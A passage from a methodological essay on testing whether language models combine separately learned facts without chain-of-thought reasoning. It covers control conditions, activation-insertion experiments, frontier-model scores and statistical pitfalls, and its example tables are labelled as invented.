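| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 37% | 21% |

The original models answer roughly 52% of these questions correctly and the fine-tuned models roughly 30%, so fine-tuning accounts for only the difference of about 22 percentage points. When the original model got a question right, the fine-tuned models got the matching question right 35–37% of the time.

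Under the strict score, a reply counts as correct only if it gives the right answer in the first clause and never names the bridge entity or the old answer. A model that writes "Latvia" before "Latvian" has put part of its reasoning into words. About a third or more of the correct answers from the models' own facts fail the strict score, so the 51–54% overstates how often the models combine facts without writing out the intermediate step, but the gap between old and new facts remains.

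Facts the models already knew also allow shortcuts, since the original training data may have stated some of the conclusions. In a related test on Qwen2.5-7B, Shi replaced the person or thing in each question with one that had a different bridge entity. The model still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the questions, presumably from a habit unrelated to the bridge. Excluding those questions barely changed the model's average.

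For the second reference, Shi recorded the original model's representation of the bridge entity while that model read a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia", and inserted it into the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model then needed only the second fact to complete a sentence about the official language of Lipnitskaya's country.

On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Llama reached 35–45% and Qwen3 45–51%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depends on what the inserted state represents, not on the disturbance itself.

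In the original models, insertion helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones, where too few layers remain to look up the second fact. Fine-tuning had trained the models to output "Latvia" at the end of their processing, but at the layers where the second step needs it, the state was no more similar to Latvia than before training. Zhang and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier research, in which models retrieved the right bridge entity but their later layers often didn't use it.

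The representation of the bridge accounts for most of the failure, but fine-tuning probably somewhat damaged the second step as well. With the same insertion, the original models scored 68%, 57% and 58%, several points more than the fine-tuned ones. Shi concludes that fine-tuning leaves the second step intact and that only the representation of the bridge is wrong, which is slightly stronger than these scores justify.

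A further result points to how the model stores the fact. Shi's training method adds a term that pulls the model's state at the description of the bridge towards its state at the entity's name. With this method, the three models got 62–71% of the bridge questions right, more than they got from their own facts, so the own-facts score is a useful reference but not a ceiling.

Shi also retrained Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew, then tested it on questions that combined those facts with new second steps. Before retraining, the model answered 75% of these questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true facts lowered this to 57%, while Shi's method raised it to 89%. Neither method gave the model new information, so a conflict between new and old facts can't explain the drop.

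### Why this doesn't settle the spouse experiment

In the bridge questions Shi used for these comparisons, the model learned the second fact in its original training. In the spouse experiment, the second fact is also new and concerns an invented person for whom the model has no earlier representation, so inserting a good representation of Hay might not help.

Balesni and colleagues tried to train Llama to perform the first step. They added an objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay at the words "Russ's spouse", in layer 10 of 32. This didn't improve the two-hop score. The model learned to form the right representations for the training questions, but on the test questions they stayed close to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether a correct representation of Hay would have been enough.

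The researchers also considered whether the model stored the two facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in an earlier layer than the spouse. If fine-tuning placed facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%, so a chance-level score needs another explanation.

To force the facts into the right order, the researchers trained the model in stages, which lowered its recall and its chain-of-thought score, though not to zero. As a positive control for the staging, they also trained a model in the same stages with all its layers free. Without it, they couldn't have distinguished a failure to combine the facts from the side effects of an unusual training schedule.

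### How frontier models combine real facts

Testing a model on two real facts requires no fine-tuning, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, but memorized answers are a greater risk. Balesni and colleagues ran this test on 19 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. They counted only questions for which the model got both single facts right, and dropped those it could still answer when the question left out the first item or its link to the bridge. Many models scored zero without chain of thought in most categories, although the gap seemed to be shrinking in larger models.

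In *Omanic*, a 2026 test of multi-step questions, models that answered every step correctly still got only about 60% of the full questions right when they answered directly. This supports the view that knowing facts and combining them are different abilities. Yang and colleagues found that the best models could combine facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Many of Shi's questions use a country as the bridge, which may be why models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did so well on their own facts. A fair positive control should use the same type of bridge as the main test, which in the spouse experiment is a person.

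Ryan Greenblatt designed a harder dataset to reduce guessing and memorization, and reported the measurements in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Each question begins with a fact that gives a number, such as someone's age at death, and uses that number to look up something unrelated. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium.

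Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as just another name for Andrew Johnson. The model had to answer immediately, and any text before the answer counted as an error, apart from a few fixed phrases such as "the answer is".

| Model and prompt | Two facts | Three facts |
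|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Like the repeated "Let me think" that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, it adds no facts. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the count. The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-fact questions and 3.9% on three-fact questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-fact questions.

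Greenblatt ran the dataset's good positive controls on Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. With tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and the question repeated, it answered every two- and three-step question correctly without chain of thought. But when it had to recall the facts itself, still without chain of thought, it did worse than Opus 4, getting less than a third of the two-fact questions right. Missing facts and unclear questions can't explain a gap that large. They could still explain part of GPT-4's low score, since an older model may not know as many award winners.

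A model that can recall a fact may also fail to reason from it if recall is difficult. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of more familiar facts, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt had only a tentative explanation for the drop.

The Gemini scores are the least certain because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the reply for the model and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but the service might sometimes have hidden the reasoning. He thought there was a bit less than a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Hidden reasoning should also have helped on questions with four facts, but Gemini scored close to chance on those.

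Newer models go further. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 invented questions, with at least 20 attempts at each. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. It identifies the inventor as the namesake of the airport serving a capital on the Danube. Subramani asked this question in several forms, each giving away one more step than the last.

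| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Each form is a positive control for the others. Astra's perfect score in the last row shows that it can handle the airport, the surname and the element, so its failures in the first row must come from the added steps. The service reported no reasoning text for any reply. The test is informal, and it uses hand-picked questions and has no error bars. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a larger set of tasks and also shows a clear improvement on problems with several dependent steps, including chained look-ups.

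### What small models can tell us about larger ones

These results rule out one reading of the early experiments, that language models in general can't combine separately learned facts without writing them down. They also show the risk of extrapolating from models that barely have the ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and asked them for a birth year that took one extra link to find. Guessing among the three people would score 33%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), did better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

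Small models may also fail because they have seen too few examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four facts. The models could learn to answer immediately, but as the chains got longer, the training data they needed grew exponentially and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. A model that fails on three facts might therefore succeed with more layers or more training data.

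Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model wouldn't have changed their result, because size can't make up for training text that never combined facts about the people in question. Their own results support this only for models of up to 774 million parameters. The results from frontier models don't contradict them, since the internet mentions Nobel laureates and chemical elements together in many combinations, even if it never pairs a particular laureate with a particular element.

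For the same reason, the success of Gemini and Astra doesn't show that they would pass the spouse test. They are larger than Llama 3 8B, but they were also using facts from their original training, and Shi found that this alone makes a large difference in small models. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 still answered only 38% of the bridge questions after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 61% when it used facts from its original training. To separate the effects of size and fine-tuning, researchers would have to train a current frontier model on the same 693 triplets and test it with and without chain of thought.

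## How should several controls be read together?

A single control rules out one explanation of a score, so researchers usually have to combine several. The experiment below and its numbers are invented. Researchers fine-tune a model on documents about 1,000 made-up couples. Some documents state who is married to whom, and others state where people were born. The researchers then ask the model where a person's spouse was born and require it to answer immediately.

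| Condition | What the model has to work with | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Nothing about these people | 2% |
| Shuffled prompts | Both facts, but the question names someone else | 5% |
| Missing premise | The birthplaces, and marriages of unrelated people | 6% |
| Scrambled facts | The birthplaces, and marriages to the wrong spouses | 5% |
| Premises in weights | Both facts, in separate training documents | 24% |
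| Facts in the prompt | Both facts, among those of ten other couples | 80% |
| Conclusion-trained | Documents that state where each spouse was born | 97% |

The first four rows estimate what a model would score without using the marriages. The highest of these scores, 6%, is the strictest floor, so the gain is 24 − 6 = 18 points. The recovered share is 18 / (80 − 6) = 18/74, or about 24%, which matches the raw score only by coincidence. Subtracting the untrained baseline instead would give a gain of 22 points, but the model can score four of those without using the marriages.

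Using the highest of several control scores as the baseline slightly understates the gain, because that score is partly high by chance. If the shuffled, missing-premise and scrambled scores were all truly 5%, with independent standard errors of 1 point, the highest would average nearly 6%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main comparison before they see any results. The missing-premise control is the natural choice, since it comes closest to testing the same model without the needed fact.

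The 97% result shows that this kind of training can store an answer and that the model can give it in the test. The 80% result shows that the original model can combine the two facts when it reads them. Most of the gap between 24% and 80% therefore comes from how the model retrieves or uses facts in its weights.

The scrambled model's 5% score counts only answers that fit the true marriages. The control is convincing only if the model also scores about 24% on answers that fit the false marriages.

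### Changing one number at a time

| Changed score | Gain | Recovered share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | 24% | The model uses the marriages, but not often |
| Missing premise at 22% | 2 points | 3% | The model hardly needs the marriages |
| Facts in the prompt at 26% | 18 points | 90% | The task is too hard for the model |
| Conclusion-trained at 30% | 18 points | 24% | The training or the answer format is at fault |

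If the missing-premise score were 22%, the claim would have almost no support. A model might reach 22% without training on the marriages if the researchers had given many spouses matching surnames, because it could then guess who was married to whom. Neither of the other trained controls would reveal this guessing. The shuffled score would stay low because the model would still give different answers for different people, and the scrambled documents state marriages that contradict the surnames.

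A recovered share of 90% can be misleading when the prompt score is 26%, because the model fails about three-quarters of the questions even when it can read the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, most models scored close to chance on a two-hop question even though the prompt stated all the facts in seven short sentences. Changing the wording, answer format or topic made little difference. If researchers had fine-tuned those models on the same facts, a low score would not have been evidence about memory.

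A conclusion-trained score of 30% means the model can't reliably give even answers it was trained on, so 24% may be close to the most that this training can achieve. The score of 80% with the facts in the prompt suggests that the question is clear. The main remaining explanations are that the training didn't store the facts well or that it damaged the model's ability to answer in the required form. The 18-point gain over the missing-premise model is still valid, because that model had the same faulty training.

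Training choices can have effects this large in practice. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that Gemma 3 12B had negligible test scores after all its layers were fine-tuned on the hidden cities and functions. Fine-tuning a single layer on the same kind of data gave a high score on a function and some success on a city, probably because it overfitted less. Someone who had tried only the first method could easily have concluded that Gemma could not do the task.

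### Three runs are not 3,000 observations

Suppose the 24% is the average of three fine-tuning runs that scored 20%, 24% and 28% on the same 1,000 questions. The error on that average depends heavily on what the researchers count as an independent observation.

| Treated as independent | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers | 0.8 points | 22–26% |
| 1,000 questions | At most 1.4 points | 21–27% |
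| 3 runs | 2.3 points | 14–34% |

The first row uses the usual formula for a proportion, √(0.24 × 0.76 / 3,000), which assumes that the answers are independent. But all 1,000 answers from one run share the same training, so a lucky run makes more of them correct. The last row instead divides the standard deviation between runs, 4 points, by √3. Its interval is wider still because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread, so the multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96. Treating the answers as independent makes the standard error about three times too small and the interval more than six times too narrow.

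Pseudoreplication is counting dependent observations as independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends reducing each run to one number, calculating the error from those numbers, and using at least ten runs. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) gives an example from its own data, in which a set of differences was statistically significant when 90 pairs of results were treated as independent. Many of those pairs were two readings of the same trained model, and when the analysis accounted for this, the differences were not significant.

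Scores on different questions can also be correlated within a run. If 1,000 questions consist of 100 facts in ten wordings each, a model that lacks a fact will probably miss all ten. With *m* questions per fact and a correlation of *r* between scores on the same fact, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). For ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

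More questions or more sampled answers don't make up for too few training runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of secure and insecure code, training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on insecure code made it 0.33 points more misaligned with one random seed (p = 0.057) and 0.37 points less misaligned with the other (p = 0.038). Each p-value comes from comparing just two trained models, so it can't account for variation between seeds.

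In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The model reasoned in Greek every time, but its accuracy varied by 7.7 points, so a stable result on one measure is little evidence that others are stable. The researchers estimated that such comparisons would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

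The names and cities in the training data are worth varying along with the seed. If every run uses the same couples, the spread between runs doesn't show what would happen with different ones. Treutlein and colleagues calculated the error bars in *Connecting the Dots* across fine-tuned models, each with its own names, wordings and document order. But every model used the same five hidden cities, so the error bars don't show how much the results would vary with other cities.

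### Sharing facts between conditions

Researchers can reduce the noise by training every condition on the same sets of people, in matched runs, and calculating the difference between conditions within each set. The table gives five invented sets whose averages match the main example.

| Set of couples | Both premises | Missing premise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 3% | 14 |
| B | 21% | 1% | 20 |
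| C | 24% | 8% | 16 |
| D | 27% | 11% | 16 |
| E | 31% | 7% | 24 |
| Average | 24% | 6% | 18 |

Because the sets in the two columns match, researchers can calculate the standard error from the spread of the paired differences. The difference of 18 points then has a standard error of 1.8 and a 95% interval of about 13 to 23. If the sets were unrelated, the standard error would be 3.0 and the interval about 11 to 25. Some sets are easier than others in both conditions, perhaps because their cities are easier to guess, and subtracting one matched score from the other removes most of that variation.

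The general formula is

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

so pairing helps only if the scores in the two conditions tend to rise and fall together. Sharing the facts probably does more for this than sharing the seed, since two runs with different documents soon diverge even if they start identically. If the covariance is zero, pairing gains nothing and slightly widens the interval, because the researchers have five differences to work with instead of ten scores.

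Comparing two models question by question also helps, but it only makes the comparison of those two particular models more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a programming test with 164 problems, on which a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing two models problem by problem, after averaging repeated answers, reduces the standard error of their difference to 1–2 points. With only one training run of each model, researchers still wouldn't know whether the missing premise or random variation in training caused the difference.

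### An interval for the recovered share

The recovered share needs its own interval, because both its numerator and its denominator contain error. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method due to the statistician Edgar Fieller. As before, *W* is the score from weights, *C* the score with the facts in the prompt and *F* the floor. For each possible share *R*, researchers calculate

(*W* − *F*) − *R*(*C* − *F*)

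which would be zero if *R* were right and the scores had no error. The interval contains every *R* for which the result is within about two standard errors of zero. The next table assumes independent standard errors of 2 points on all three scores, with *W* at 24% and *F* at 6%.

| Score with the facts in the prompt | Recovered share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 17% to 31% |
| 26% | 90% | 66% to 121% |
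| 10% | 450% | No finite interval |

In the last row, *C* − *F* is 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, so it could easily be zero, and the share could be arbitrarily large or negative. Franz notes that a method that always returns a finite interval can be badly overconfident in such cases. Reporting the share only when its interval is finite causes a similar problem, because the published intervals no longer contain the true value 95% of the time.

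### When the starting model changes

All the comparisons so far start from one original model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. They used OLMo3, an open model whose developers released many checkpoints (copies saved during its original training), and fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same three tasks: hidden functions, hidden cities and insecure code.

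The models' ability to name the function or city rose and fell between checkpoints. The insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely. The researchers averaged their results over four random seeds.

The same instability appeared when the facts were in the prompt. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3-32B 90 harmless biographical details about Hitler, without his name, then asked it who the person was and asked for further facts, such as his doctor's name. After 2 trillion tokens of training, the model identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. So the in-context reference can depend on the checkpoint as much as the score from weights does. But the test had only five questions, each asked 200 times, so its 1,000 answers are far from independent.

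Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable across the same checkpoints, so they would not have revealed the swings. Wen and colleagues also found similar swings when they measured probabilities instead of accuracy, and merging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. They ran these checks on tests that used prompts, so the checks support the fine-tuning results only indirectly. Their explanation is that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the model, and that recent training data can affect which one the model uses, though for fine-tuning they offer this only as a conjecture.

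A baseline from one checkpoint is valid for experiments that start from that checkpoint. If all seven conditions in the invented experiment use it, the 18-point gain fairly measures how much the marriages helped that model. But researchers can't subtract one checkpoint's untrained or missing-premise score from another checkpoint's result. They also can't assume that the gain is typical of the model family, or that a failure at one checkpoint reveals a limit of the architecture. Researchers who compare a small model with a large one at a single checkpoint each could easily mistake variation between checkpoints for an effect of size.

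Testing more checkpoints from the same training run helps only partly, since they share their initial weights and most of their training data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a claim about one trained model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. The original BERT beat all 25 on one test and did worse than all of them on another, although small differences in the training set-up may have contributed. They recommend applying each change to several of these models, comparing each changed model with its own unchanged version, and resampling both the models and the test questions to estimate the error. Repeating the original training of a current frontier model is far too expensive, so most claims have to stay limited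 to the model tested.

### Which controls does each claim need?

| Claim | Least set of controls | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changed the model's behaviour | Missing-premise control, with several matched runs | The documents may have made an answer more likely for every question |
| The link between the facts matters | The above, and scrambled facts marked against both the true and the false links | The model may have learned only which words go together |
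| The model composes the facts | The above, models trained on each premise alone, a search for the conclusion in the training text, and questions on which word association gives a different answer | The model may have combined the facts during training |
| The model composes them at test time | The above, and a change to the internal state for the bridge entity during the test | Other questions, models or checkpoints may use another route |

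These are the requirements for a claim of success. A claim that a model can't compose facts also needs the direct questions, the in-context reference and a positive control, since those rule out the other causes of a low score.

The invented experiment supports the claim that the fact changed behaviour. If the scrambled model's answers match the false marriages, the experiment also supports the claim that the link matters. To support the claim that the model composes facts, the researchers could give each spouse two cities, one of birth and one of residence. A model that merely associates the spouse with both cities would often confuse them, unlike one that applies the right relation.

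### Why behaviour can't show when the reasoning happened

No behavioural control fully separates a model that stored its conclusions during training from one that works them out when asked, because both can give the same answers. This is true even of correcting a premise. If further training teaches a model that Russ has a new wife, and its answer changes to her birthplace, the model may have looked up the new marriage when asked, or the training may also have changed the stored conclusion.

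Krasheninnikov and colleagues faced the same ambiguity over why their models relied more on definitions with the reliable tag. Training on one document may push the weights in a direction that also helps with others, or the model may retrieve stored information selectively when it answers. Averaging each update over more documents weakened the effect, which fits the first explanation, but both could be true.

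With hidden cities, the answer can also differ from one step to the next. A vector at each city's code name stored the city's identity, so Gemma didn't need to process the distances again during the test, but it could still have worked out the typical dish then. Vectors trained with different seeds pointed in quite different directions, so similar behaviour doesn't imply the same internal solution.

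Researchers have to inspect and change the model's internals to find out what happens during the test. Zhang and colleagues began by reading the internal states of their small two-hop model as if they were its output. The bridge entity already had a high probability by layer 5, before the model had moved on to the second fact. This shows where the model represents the bridge entity, but the model may not use that representation.

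In Shi's experiments, inserting a good representation of the bridge entity improved the fine-tuned models' answers, which shows that they could use it. The reverse experiment used models trained with the new method, which answered 51–53% of the questions correctly. Putting the old entity back at the bridge lowered this to 12–31%, so these models relied on the bridge for many of their answers. The remaining correct answers may have come from another route, or the replacement may have been incomplete.

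An intervention needs controls too, because any change to the internal state might disrupt the answer. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested a model that reuses its layers on chains of ten facts. The researchers replaced the state for an intermediate entity with one from a chain that had reached a different entity. The next entities in the chain changed to match, although how far the change spread depended on where they made it. As a control, they inserted a state from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different route, and the answer stayed the same in more than 98% of cases. This shows that the effect depended on which entity the state represented, rather than on the replacement itself. The result is strong evidence of reasoning at test time, but it comes from one checkpoint of a specialized model, and outside researchers can't run the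 same test on a commercial model whose internal states aren't public.
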